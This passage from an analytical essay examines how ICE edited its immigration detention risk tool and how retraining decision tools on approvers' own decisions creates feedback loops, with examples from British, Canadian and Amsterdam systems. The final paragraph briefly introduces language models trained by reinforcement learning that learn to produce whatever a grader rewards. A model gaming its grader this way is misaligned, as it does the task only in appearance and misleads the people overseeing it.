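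### Which assumptions fail in real agencies

No agency has a tool that can pick out exactly the 30 dangerous people, and a designer can't exploit information he doesn't have. Suppose the best available model splits the 100 people into a group of 40, of whom 24 are dangerous, and a group of 60, of whom 6 are dangerous. The designer can add only ten people from the second group before the chance of danger among those flagged drops below 50 per cent, so he gets 50 detentions instead of the 60 he could get with a perfect tool. Improving a tool's predictions can therefore increase its designer's power as well as its usefulness.

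The designer may not know how many people are dangerous either. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is and faces an experienced judge who does. In the detention example, a designer who believes that 30 people in 100 are dangerous flags all of them and three in every seven of the rest. If only 25 are dangerous, about 44 per cent of the people flagged are dangerous. An approver who knows this will release everyone, so a designer who is unsure has reason to flag fewer people who aren't dangerous. In practice the approver may not know the true figure any better than the designer does, since neither sees what detained people would have done.

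Xu and Dean assume that the judge has no private information, which is false wherever officials meet people or read documents that never enter the database. They acknowledge this and present their results as the limits of control under perfect conditions.

Approvers also don't calculate probabilities as these models require. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring experiment, 376 of the 961 people who received advice misunderstood something about how their algorithm worked, although an explanation was on the screen. Approvers in the field studies erred in both directions, so their mistakes could give a designer more or less control than the theory predicts.

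Finally, the designer in these models has a single aim and knows the approver precisely. In Ms Doyle's agency, a contractor may have chosen the target and a manager the cut-off, without either having a view on how many claims Mr Pratt should refuse. A manager who does have a view does not need most of the theory, because he can change the tool, see how the caseworkers respond, and change it again.

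## How a US immigration detention tool was edited to match preferred decisions

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) spent years changing a detention tool to match preferred decisions. ICE arrests and deports people who have no permission to be in the country, and its Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) recommends whether to detain or release them while their cases continue. ICE first tried the tool in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013. The tool then guided 350,000 to 450,000 decisions a year, as Evans and Koulish report in *Manipulating Risk* (2020).

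Evans and Koulish had to sue to find out how the tool worked. When they and several colleagues asked for the scoring rules in 2014, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, replied that it had no such records. DHS settled the lawsuit the day before President Trump took office in January 2017, and eventually released more than 1,700 pages of rules, training materials and memos. Evans and Koulish also asked for the evidence behind the choice of risk factors and their weights, but received none.

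### The scores, the table and the supervisor

The tool takes criminal records and immigration histories from government databases, and an officer adds answers from an interview. The tool first checks whether the person is especially vulnerable, for example because of pregnancy or serious illness, and whether a statute requires detention. If no statute does, ICE has discretion to detain the person, release them under supervision, or set a bond, a sum they can pay to leave detention.

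The public-safety score starts with the charge that brought the person to ICE's attention. In the first version, the least serious charges were worth 2 points and the most serious 7. Past convictions added points, usually fewer for older convictions, and suspected gang membership added 7.

The flight-risk score could be negative because ties to the community subtracted points. Having a US citizen spouse or child subtracted 2 points. Living with close family, staying at one address for six months and having a lawyer each subtracted 1. Having no stable address added 2 points, and having a final deportation order with no appeal pending added 5.

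Policy preferences affected the scores from the start. A charge of drink-driving was worth 7 points, as many as a charge of kidnapping, although the designers had rated drink-driving as a low-severity offence. When the tool then recommended a security level for a detained person, it gave the same charge its ordinary low value. Evans and Koulish infer that the designers knew 7 points overstated the danger. Another possible explanation is that a drunk driver may be dangerous on the road and harmless in detention. But the tool treated domestic violence the same way, and this second explanation is less convincing for that charge.

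The tool sorted each score into a low, medium or high band, and a table turned the two bands into a recommendation. ICE rewrote the table in January 2014 and again in February 2015:

| Public safety | Flight risk | From 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Detain, with bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
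| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain |
| Medium | High | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond | Detain |
| High | Medium | Detain, with bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Detain, with bond | Detain | Detain |

Other rules applied to vulnerable people, people with existing deportation orders and people whom a statute required ICE to detain.

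The officer who ran the assessment recorded whether they agreed with the recommendation and gave reasons if they didn't. A supervisor then made the final decision. The supervisor's screen showed the two risk levels and the recommendation, and they could open the individual factors but didn't have to. Supervisors who overrode the recommendation had to write a justification.

"Supervisor" in the table stands for "supervisor to determine", meaning the tool made no recommendation. The supervisor could then detain or release the person without overriding the tool, and so without writing a justification. Each time ICE moved a group of people into this category, it gave supervisors more freedom and removed some possible overrides from the statistics.

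A detainee could ask an immigration judge to review a discretionary decision, but the judge, the detainee and the detainee's lawyer did not see the tool's results. Evans and Koulish argue that ICE's first decision was often final, because many detainees had no lawyer to help them ask for a hearing, and judges had refused bond in about 54 per cent of hearings since 2001.

### The edit of January 2014

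Supervisors soon ordered more detention than the tool recommended. Early in 2013, the tool recommended detention without bond in 47 per cent of cases, but supervisors ordered it in 76 per cent. They were also more lenient in some cases, releasing 10 per cent of people although the tool recommended release for fewer than 1 per cent.

By that February they were overriding a quarter of all recommendations. The most common reason was that the tool recommended bond for people in expedited removal, a fast deportation process without a court hearing, although the law required ICE to detain them. The overrides had exposed a legal error, and within months ICE corrected it by changing the tool to recommend detention without bond in these cases.

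The second most common reason was drink-driving. Supervisors rejected the recommendation to offer bond in about 30 per cent of drink-driving cases, because ICE's field offices had their own policies. Some offices automatically detained anyone with a drink-driving offence, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE had promoted the tool as a way to make detention decisions more uniform across the country, so it could have told the offices to abandon these policies. Instead, the tool's designers planned to check whether its scores matched current ICE policy and change the scores if necessary.

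ICE made the larger edit in January 2014. Headquarters said in a memo that the changes would bring the tool closer to the agency's priorities and to the decisions officers were already making. It expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". ICE narrowed the low public-safety band from 0–4 points to 0–3 and lowered the start of the high band from 12 points to 9. It also raised the severity of several offences, including drug possession, and lowered that of others, such as petty theft.

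A hypothetical case shows the effect of the new bands. Mr Silva crossed the border without permission in 2006. In 2013 the police stop him for a traffic offence, and he has one earlier traffic conviction from 2011. Each offence is worth 2 points, so his public-safety score is 4. He has lived for years with his daughter, a US citizen, and carries valid identification, so his flight-risk score is −5. In December 2013 both scores count as low, and the tool recommends release. A month later he is no more dangerous, but the new bands class his public-safety score as medium, and the screen shows "supervisor to determine".

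Evans and Koulish found that ICE based the change on supervisors' decisions to detain people with criminal records. The documents contained no evidence that people the tool had rated as low risk had gone on to commit new crimes. An agency would need such evidence to improve the tool's predictions, but it could reduce overrides using only its supervisors' past decisions.

The same edit also made the tool recommend release more often for people with community ties and no criminal record. ICE increased the deduction for several ties to 3 points each and raised the upper limit of the low flight-risk band from −5 to −2. Suppose a woman with no record has lived for a year with her husband, a US citizen. Under the old rules, she would have scored −4 for flight risk, and the tool would have left the decision to a supervisor. Under the new rules, she would have scored −9, and the tool would have recommended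 release. The tool also began recommending release for anyone with a low public-safety risk and a medium flight risk.

An edit like this can reduce overrides without changing any decisions. Suppose 100 people have Mr Silva's scores, and supervisors detain the same 60 of them under both versions. Under the old version, supervisors override the tool 60 times and write a justification each time. The new version makes no recommendation, so there are no overrides. The edit could change outcomes only for the other 40 people, whose supervisors may have accepted "release" partly to avoid writing a justification and can now detain them without one.

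For a lawsuit over ICE's later no-release policy, Hausman (2020), in *Declaration of David Hausman*, analysed about 20,000 decisions by the agency's New York office. The office detained 60 per cent of people without bond in both 2013 and 2014, so the edit had no obvious effect on the overall rate. The number of people whom the tool rated low on both scores rose from 151 to 331, and the share of them detained without bond fell from 44 to 35 per cent. These figures are consistent with an edit that moved recommendations in both directions, though one office can't represent the country.

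Relying on overrides to find faults also works less well when most approvers lean the same way. Evans and Koulish found that the tool apparently treated anyone facing deportation for violating a protection order as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had not included that ground in the mandatory detention law. The mistake may have led ICE to deny bond to thousands of people who were eligible for it, yet Evans and Koulish seem to have been the first to notice. Supervisors who wanted to detain people had objected quickly when the tool wrongly recommended bond, but they had little reason to object to an error that favored detention.

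### Enforcement priorities as flight risk

In November 2014, President Obama announced new deportation priorities, which put recent arrivals and people with certain criminal records first. In February 2015, ICE rewrote the tool to match those priorities.

The biggest change was to the flight-risk score. Anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014 received 14 points, and a score of 9 or more counted as high risk. ICE stopped counting most of the usual signs of flight risk, such as having absconded before. A woman who crossed the border in March 2014 to ask for asylum could take off at most 6 points for community ties, so she could not get below a medium flight risk. A man who had entered in 2005, received a deportation order in 2010 and evaded it could score 1, which was low.

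Evans and Koulish object that the date someone crossed the border doesn't show whether they will attend a hearing. The government may well want to deport recent arrivals first, but the US Supreme Court has accepted immigration detention because it prevents people from absconding or endangering others. Evans and Koulish therefore consider detention based on these scores unconstitutional. The label also made it harder for a supervisor to exercise judgement, because "high flight risk" looked like a prediction about the person, and a supervisor who took it as one would have misunderstood what the tool was measuring.

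The edit also made some of the scoring more lenient. Ordinary traffic offences no longer added points, so Mr Silva's public-safety score fell to 0. His flight risk stayed low because he had arrived before 2014 and had no deportation order, and the tool again recommended release. Over about fourteen months, its recommendation on the same facts had gone from "release" to "supervisor to determine" and back.

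ICE removed the recommendation to offer bond to people with higher scores. Supervisors could still set a bond, but in New York they almost stopped doing so. The office set 559 bonds in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016.

The missing option can't explain everything that happened in New York. The tool could still recommend release, but outright releases also fell, from 1,025 in 2014 to 116 in 2015. The office handled about half as many cases in 2015, and it may have been arresting fewer of the people it would previously have released, as the new priorities intended. It was detaining 92 per cent of people without bond that year, well before President Trump took office.

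### How officers' disagreement changed

*The Human Factor*, a working paper by Koulish and Calvo (2019), studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016. ICE used 19 versions of the tool in those years, though many of the changes were negligible. Koulish and Calvo call the written disagreements of officers and supervisors "dissent" and compare it in cases with low and high public-safety risk. If officers object much more often when the tool rates someone as low risk, they probably want more detention than it recommends.

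In version 2.3, which ICE used around the 2012 election, officers dissented in 32.6 per cent of low-risk cases and 17.8 per cent of high-risk cases, a gap of 14.9 percentage points when calculated from unrounded rates. By version 6.3, used from 2015 until the 2016 election, the rates had fallen to 20.3 and 1.7 per cent, but the gap had grown to 18.6 points. These figures come from the paper's regression tables. One caption apparently swaps two of the four rates and so gives gaps of 12.3 and 16.1 points, but the gap grew on those figures too.

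To work out how much of the gap reflects officers' attitudes, Koulish and Calvo split it into two parts:

d_L − d_H = (x_L − x_H) × ρ_H + (ρ_L − ρ_H) × x_L.

Here d_L and d_H are the dissent rates in low-risk and high-risk cases. The x terms are the circumstances of the cases, such as the flight-risk rating and the office's caseload, and the ρ terms measure how strongly officers react to them. The first part of the sum is the gap that would remain if officers reacted to low-risk cases as they do to high-risk ones. The second part comes from the difference in their reactions, which Koulish and Calvo call punitive bias. This part accounts for 4.7 of the 14.9 points in version 2.3 and 9.9 of the 18.6 in version 6.3.

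"Bias" may be too strong a word for the second part, because that part includes everything the model leaves out. It would increase even if an officer had good reason to reject a low-risk rating, such as something alarming in the file.

The measure also treats dissent in high-risk cases as leniency, which may be wrong for the early versions. Until 2014 the tool recommended bond for everyone with a high public-safety score. An officer who wanted to deny bond had to disagree with the tool, and the measure would have counted that as leniency. Later versions recommended detention without bond in these cases, and dissent almost disappeared. It may have fallen partly because ICE had changed the recommendation to the one officers wanted.

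Dissent also changed a lot while the tool stayed the same. It fell from about 30 to about 15 per cent in the year after the 2012 election, when officers were still getting used to version 2.3. It rose from about 4 to almost 14 per cent before the 2016 election, when version 6.3 had been in use for some time. Officers also dissented more on Thursdays than on Fridays.

Politics seems to partly explain why officers rejected the tool's ratings. On 26 September 2016 the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Officers rejected the tool's rating in 26 per cent of low-risk cases in the surrounding weeks, but in 43.5 per cent the day after the endorsement and 53.1 per cent the next day. The size of the jump is uncertain, because the paper's statistical model puts the average rate for the same weeks at only 7.4 per cent. But if an endorsement can change the rejection rate at all,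 an agency that edits its tool to reduce rejections may be adjusting it to its officers' politics as well as their experience.

The published version of the study, *The Human Factor* (2021), concludes that larger gaps in dissent led to more punitive scoring in later versions of the tool. But the tool had only two major edits in the period, too few to show a reliable statistical pattern. The January 2014 memo is better evidence, because in it ICE headquarters named reducing overrides as an aim.

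### The removal of "release"

On 5 June 2017 ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. DHS said the change was to comply with an executive order on border security, according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The order, which Trump signed early in his presidency, called for an end to what he called "catch and release". ICE also made the tool refer cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often. Afterwards the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

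In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) measured the effect of this sudden change by comparing decisions just before and just after 5 June. If the mix of people ICE arrested and the attitudes of its officers changed only gradually, a sudden change in decisions on that day must be due to something that happened that day. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent.

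Before the change, officers rejected the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. Once detention became the usual recommendation, they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule an officer's decision to release someone.

Hausman knows of no criminal court where judges override a tool's recommendation to detain as rarely as ICE officers did. In one example he cites, judges overrode more than half of such recommendations. He suggests that the difference may arise because judges are independent, while ICE officers answer to supervisors. Another reason may be that many ICE officers already favoured detention, as their earlier dissent suggests.

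Hausman's data do not include nationality, race or other demographic details, so he could not tell whether the change affected some groups more than others. ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time, and he could not separate their effect from that of the new recommendations. This kind of study also cannot distinguish the software's effect from that of any other instruction that took effect on the same day. The executive order is a less likely explanation, because officers had known about it for months.

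The New York figures suggest that the software was not the only influence on the office's decisions. In 2018 the office assessed 163 people whom the tool rated low on both scores. The tool recommended detention for 19 of them and left the other 144 to a supervisor, who could release any of them without writing a justification. The office released five of the 163. In 2016, when the tool could still recommend release, it had released 47 of 113.

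In his declaration, Hausman said that the change in the tool's recommendations had triggered the change in New York's decisions. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a University of Maryland paper about the same area, instead blames officers for using the tool to impose blanket detention on low-risk people. The figures fit both accounts. A supervisor who no longer saw "release" may have taken its absence as an instruction to detain, or welcomed the freedom to do so.

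Written justifications seem to have been a weak check on supervisors. HSToday reports that an audit by the DHS inspector general found 11,754 releases that went against the tool's recommendation. ICE staff had not adequately justified the release in 190 of the 266 cases the auditors sampled (71 per cent). The office responsible for overseeing the process had disbanded in January 2017, and ICE had not given the job to anyone else. The releases also show that officers sometimes overrode a recommendation to detain, though only in a tiny share of cases.

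### Pressure from below and from above

In *Punishing with Impunity* (2021), Koulish and Evans distinguish "subversion from the bottom" by officers from "subversion from the top" through changes to the tool. They argue that ICE officers defeated an attempt by political appointees to reduce detention. By 2019, the agency was detaining nearly everyone without bond, whatever their risk level.

The January 2014 edit is the clearest case of pressure from lower-level staff. Supervisors had no authority to change the scores, but each override decided one case and also entered the record that headquarters used to revise the tool. A supervisor in one city could therefore affect recommendations for people in another. Headquarters still chose to edit the tool. It could have kept the scores and accepted a high override rate, or tested whether the people supervisors wanted to detain were more dangerous.

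ICE changed the tool in February 2015 and June 2017, each time to carry out the president's policy. The 2017 change had a measured effect on outcomes and closely fits the definition of proxy control. ICE's leadership did not decide any individual case, and officers and supervisors kept their power to release people. Reuters did not report the change until a year after ICE made it.

The two kinds of pressure should affect outcomes differently. An edit that copies approvers' past decisions should raise the agreement rate but have little effect on outcomes, at least at first, while an edit that imposes a new policy should change them. The evidence roughly fits. New York's detention rate was the same before and after the 2014 edit, while national releases halved in June 2017. But the agreement rate could also have risen in 2017, because the tool stopped recommending release and officers had been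 rejecting most of those recommendations. A rising agreement rate therefore can't show which kind of pressure led to an edit.

It is less clear how far ICE's leaders could have used the tool to change decisions that officers felt strongly about, because in 2017 the leadership and many officers wanted the same thing. The Obama administration had hoped the tool would make officers more lenient, but officers rejected most of its release recommendations, and headquarters eventually adjusted the tool to suit them. Still, releases halved in 2017 when the tool stopped recommending them, so some officers had evidently been releasing people because the tool recommended it.

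### The tool in 2025 and 2026

ICE was still recording the tool's results in late 2025. The Department of Justice's *Notice of Certificate of Compliance* (2025), a court filing from that November, lists people whom ICE had detained, with columns for each person's risk to public safety, risk of flight and "RCA Final Decision". The list does not show whether the tool could once again recommend release.

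By then the recommendation mattered in fewer cases, because the second Trump administration had reinterpreted the law on who was eligible for release. ICE issued interim guidance on 8 July 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*. The new policy made detention mandatory for many people ICE was trying to deport, including some who had lived in the country for years. Under that reading, no supervisor would have the discretion to release Mr Silva, even if his scores were as low as possible.

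The policy also came as enforcement was growing rapidly. *One Year of Immigration Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration* (Blair and Hausman, 2026) found that deportations from within the United States increased fivefold over the administration's first year.

On 28 April 2026, the federal appeals court in New York rejected the mandatory detention policy, as Montoya-Galvez reports in *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy* (2026). The judges called it the "broadest mass-detention-without-bond mandate in our Nation's history". Where courts reject the policy, ICE can again choose whether to detain people like Mr Silva, and the tool's recommendation can affect what happens to them.

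## Retraining on the approvers' own decisions

ICE edited its detention tool by hand, and a memo recorded that headquarters wanted fewer overrides. An agency that retrains its tool on past cases can get the same result without anyone proposing it. The agency stores the approvers' decisions on the tool's recommendations, and engineers use those decisions as labels (the answers the model learns to give) when they refit the model. The new model then predicts what the approvers would do, and its recommendations go back to the same approvers.

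*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) defines this kind of feedback loop as one in which decisions change the data used for later training or testing. There is no such loop if a case enters the data in the same form whatever the approver decides.

### Predicting outcomes or predicting decisions

Suppose the agency has n past cases. In case i, x_i stands for the recorded facts, y_i for what later happened and d_i for the final decision. A model f turns the facts into a recommendation, and engineers can fit it to minimise either of two errors:

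Error against outcomes = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(x_i) ≠ y_i]

Error against decisions = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(x_i) ≠ d_i]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two sides differ and 0 when they match, so each formula gives the share of mismatches. The code for the two formulas may differ only in the name of one column. But the error against decisions is 100 per cent minus the agreement rate, so engineers who minimise it are maximising agreement, even if nobody asked them to.

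If approvers accept everything version 1 recommends, their decisions are the same as its recommendations, and version 2 learns to repeat its mistakes. Partial deference has a milder effect. In Kentucky, Albright found that a recommendation changed about 15 bail decisions in every 100, so a model trained on those decisions would partly learn the legislature's advice as if it were the judges' opinion of the defendants.

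### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Groups A and B each contain 500 arrested people, of whom 100 are risky, meaning that they would commit a new offence if released. In each group, version 1 of a tool flags 100 people for detention, 60 of them correctly. It also correctly leaves 360 people unflagged, so it is right about 420 of the 500, or 84 per cent.

The approvers detain everyone the tool flags. They also detain 100 unflagged people from group B, whom they choose by something unrelated to risk, such as a postcode. Of the 400 unflagged people in B, 40 are risky, so the approvers' extra choices catch about 10 risky people and 90 harmless ones. Engineers then train version 2 to reproduce the approvers' decisions:

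| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People flagged in A | 100 | 100 |
| People flagged in B | 100 | 200 |
| Harmless people flagged in A | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless people flagged in B | 40 | 130 |
| Risky people missed in both groups | 80 | 70 |
| Agreement with the approvers' decisions | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 76% |

The groups are equally risky, but version 2 flags twice as many people from B. If the approvers accept all of these flags and add another 100 people from B in the same way, a third version that copies the approvers' decisions will be right in only 68 per cent of cases.

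The postcode matters in this example because a model can copy only a pattern that appears in its data. If the approvers had picked the extra 100 people at random, each unflagged person in B would have had a one-in-four chance of detention. A model that predicts the likelier decision would leave all of them unflagged, as version 1 did. Retraining can therefore remove approvers' random errors while preserving the habits they share. A tool that shows scores instead of flags would still reflect these random choices, because they would raise the scores of everyone in B.

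### Outcomes that nobody sees

The agency couldn't calculate the 76 per cent, because it doesn't know what the detained people would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes it as the difference between two probabilities:

P(Y | X) and P(Y | X, D = 1).

Y is the outcome, X is the recorded facts, and D = 1 marks the cases in which a human decision allowed the outcome to be observed. The agency wants P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome among everyone with those facts. Its records let it estimate only P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability among those whom an official chose to release.

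Similar gaps occur wherever a decision controls what happens next. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of child welfare, where an agency sees whether a child goes into foster care only if staff investigated the family. Because the agency's records lack outcomes for families staff considered safe, it can overlook children it should have helped. Bail records instead lack outcomes for the people judges considered dangerous, so the court can overlook needless detention.

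The problem also affects tests of a finished model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on lending algorithms in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented the algorithms' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

In the example of the two groups, the agency's records would make the approvers' additions look good. If the approvers had followed version 1, they would have released 800 people, of whom 80 would have reoffended. With the extra detentions they release 700, of whom 70 reoffend. The reoffending rate is 10 per cent in both cases and in both groups, the number of offences has fallen, and version 2's recommendations will match every decision. The 90 extra detainees who would not have reoffended don't appear in the figures as mistakes.

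The records do set limits on how accurate version 2 could be. It is right about 630 of the 700 released people. If all 300 detained people were harmless, its accuracy would be 63 per cent, and if all 300 were risky, it would be 93 per cent. Version 1 has the same range. The two versions disagree only about the 100 people the approvers added, and the agency has no outcomes for any of them.

Training on outcomes has a further problem when the decision changes the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* calls such changes intervention effects. Suppose 100 tenants have records like Ms Doyle's, and landlords would file to evict 60 of them without help. The agency pays all 100 the supplement, which prevents 50 of the filings. Its records then show 10 filings per 100 such tenants, so a model trained on these outcomes will rate the next tenant with a record like hers as low risk and recommend refusing the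 supplement that kept the number low.

### When an override contains information

Given these gaps, one can reasonably argue for learning from approvers. They make a decision in every case, while outcomes may be missing or take months to arrive. They may also know things that aren't in the database, as Mr Pratt does if Ms Doyle tells him about her debt to her brother. In Allegheny County, staff corrected some scores that were wrong because of a technical fault. An agency that ignored overrides when retraining its tool would lose that kind of knowledge.

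*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes learning from experts' decisions where they are very confident and from observed outcomes everywhere else. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, the court has no outcomes for such people, but the judges' agreement provides some evidence. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a mixture of decisions and outcomes in simulations, including some in which outcomes were visible only if staff investigated a report, as at a child-abuse hotline. The mixture predicted best except where the experts shared a bias. The method treats consistency as a sign of knowledge, but shared prejudice also makes decisions consistent, so approvers who all detain people from one postcode would be treated as experts.

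Overrides towards leniency are the easiest to check because engineers can see whether the people released go on to reoffend. Of the people whom version 1 flags, 60 per cent are risky, so if approvers released 20 of them at random, about 12 would reoffend. If only 3 of the 20 actually reoffend, the approvers probably knew something useful, and engineers have good reason to learn from those overrides. Engineers can't run this check on the 100 people whom approvers detained against the tool's advice, because those people had no chance to reoffend.

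For harsh overrides, an agency can sometimes compare approvers who receive similar cases, as Angelova and colleagues did with bail judges. If one judge releases people from the postcode whom her colleagues would detain, her cases show what such people do after release. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* develops this comparison into a method for training models, but describes the assumptions needed for an exact answer as too strong. The method also can't help if all the judges detain these people.

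Exact answers are especially hard to get when approvers have information that the database lacks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) then derives only a range for the performance an algorithm could achieve, and only for certain ways of measuring error. To get a single figure, it assumes that release is unrelated to risk among people with the same recorded facts, and that everyone had some chance of release. The first assumption fails if approvers use extra information well, because the people they release are then safer than others with the same record. An agency therefore can't use a method that relies on this assumption to find out whether approvers have extra information.

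Asking for reasons takes less effort and may tell the agency more. If Mr Pratt says he paid Ms Doyle because she owes her brother money, the agency can add a field for private debts and check whether they predict evictions. If he says that families with children deserve priority, he is expressing a preference, and eviction records can't show whether it is right. Even if the preference is lawful, someone with authority over the scheme should decide whether to adopt it for all 10,000 claims. Otherwise, retraining may build it into the model simply because several caseworkers share it.

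The agency can also measure whether overrides help on balance. McLaughlin and Spiess split the value of a recommendation system into the result of always following the tool and the gain or loss from people's overrides. With version 1 and the postcode habit, following the tool gives 84 per cent accuracy, and overrides lower it by 8 percentage points. Engineers who could estimate the gain or loss separately for each kind of override would know which ones to use for retraining.

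The agency could also use the records that trained version 2 to offset the postcode habit instead of copying it, by adjusting the recommendations as Xu and Dean describe. But the agency would first have to notice the habit and judge it wrong.

### British visas

Decisions can feed back into a tool even if nobody retrains a model. Britain's Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications red, amber or green by how much scrutiny they needed. The Home Office didn't reveal how it weighted the factors, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the tool used machine learning. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains how refusals could still affect later ratings.

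The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities and automatically gave applicants with those nationalities a red rating. It could add a nationality to the list because of a high number of "adverse events", which included not only visa overstays but also refused applications. A caseworker who wanted to approve a red application had to justify it to a more senior officer. Around 99.5 per cent of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59 per cent of red ones.

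Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 2 per cent of those admitted from either country overstay. Caseworkers refuse 500 applicants from the listed country and 10 from the other. Refusals and overstays both count as adverse events, so the listed country has 510 (500 refusals and 10 overstays) and the other has about 30 (10 refusals and about 20 overstays). The listed country stays on the list even though its visitors overstay at the same rate.

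The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaign group, challenged the tool in court. It argued that using nationality was racial discrimination and that the feedback loop made the tool irrational, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account by the group's barristers. The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory but suspended it from 7 August 2020, before a court could rule.

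The published approval rates don't prove that the loop operated as JCWI feared. Red applications may have been weaker to begin with, and a proper test would need the list's history and the number of refusals that counted towards each entry. But counting refusals as evidence of risk was a mistake whatever its effect, because a refusal records the caseworker's decision rather than anything the applicant did.

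The Home Office replaced the tool with a routing system that sorts applications by their likely complexity. Its student-visa guidance, *Complexity application routing solution*, allows two results, "complex" and "non-complex", based on "person-centric attributes". Inspectors examined the visitor-visa version in 2022 and 2023 and, according to the Home Office, recognised that it had "designed out" the ethical issues in the old tool. Leaving out nationality removes the loop that JCWI described, but a smaller loop could remain if an applicant's own previous refusals count as an attribute.

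### Canadian visas

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, openly uses officers' decisions as a target. Its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that a tool can scan past applications to estimate how likely an officer is to approve a similar one. Its *Uses of technology across the department* lists visitor visas and spousal applications among the work that involves machine-learned rules, while several work-permit tools use only rules that officers wrote.

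The visitor-visa system began in 2018 with online applications from China and India. Nalbandian (2021) reports that IRCC trained its models on approved applications from 2015 to 2017 (*Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*). Rules written by officers first pick out the complex cases, and the model sorts the rest into three tiers. In tier 1, the simplest, the model approves the applicant's eligibility without an officer. Officers decide eligibility in the other tiers, and they check every applicant for problems such as criminal convictions before making the final decision.

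Each day, IRCC sent 10 per cent of tier 1 applications to officers who didn't know that the model had already approved them. IRCC required the officers' decisions to match the model's at least 99 per cent of the time, and up to February 2020 they did. This is a much better check than an ordinary agreement rate, because the officers couldn't simply defer to the model. But a model that shared the officers' mistakes would also pass. The check also covers only approvals, so it can't find straightforward applicants whom the model wrongly sent to a slower queue.

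IRCC also tracks misconduct by people it has admitted. That provides some real outcomes, although people whom officers refused can't contribute any.

IRCC updated the models for China and India in January 2022 and added one for all other countries, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. Such updates create a loop if the training data includes applications that the old model approved, because the new model then learns partly from the old one's output. The officers' blind decisions would be safer labels. Nalbandian criticises IRCC for not publishing how often it retrains its models or what prompts retraining. IRCC does say that the system never creates or uses new rules on its own. France's Constitutional Council restricted this kind of self-revision in 2018.

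In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness told a parliamentary committee that IRCC's historical data seemed biased against particular groups, and that a model trained on that data would "simply regurgitate those biases". IRCC limits the damage, since its tools can't refuse an application or recommend refusal, and it trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. A biased model could still make applicants of some nationalities wait longer than others.

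A newer Canadian tool, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, may be more exposed to the problem. Since 2023, it has looked for patterns in cases where officers confirmed that applicants had tried to misuse the system, for example with fraudulent documents. IRCC then uses the patterns to choose which new applications to verify. Officers can confirm fraud only in files that somebody checks, so checking more applications of one kind will tend to produce more confirmed fraud of that kind. IRCC doesn't show the tool's output directly to the officers who make decisions, which makes them less likely to refuse someone because of a flag. But that precaution doesn't affect which files IRCC verifies or, as a result, which examples the tool can learn from later.

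### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer tool by testing and revising it before full use. The tool, "Smart Check", helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. Guo and Geiger (2025) describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

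Tests showed that an early version was biased, so the city revised it. When the city tried the new version on live applications, some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the project. The city then abandoned the tool, and the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists September 2023 as its end date.

The Amsterdam pilot is evidence about revising a model, but not about retraining one on investigators' findings, which the city never did. A revised model can pass the tests that prompted the revision and still fail on new applicants, so an agency needs to test each new version on live cases and be willing to stop. Amsterdam could also compare versions because it had kept them. If it had continued and retrained the tool on the investigators' findings, it would have had the same problem as Canada's fraud tool, because fraud goes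 undetected in applications that aren't investigated.

### Language models that learn to please a grader

Developers also train language models on judgements of their answers. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often automated, scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do the task well, but it may instead learn to produce whatever the grader rewards.

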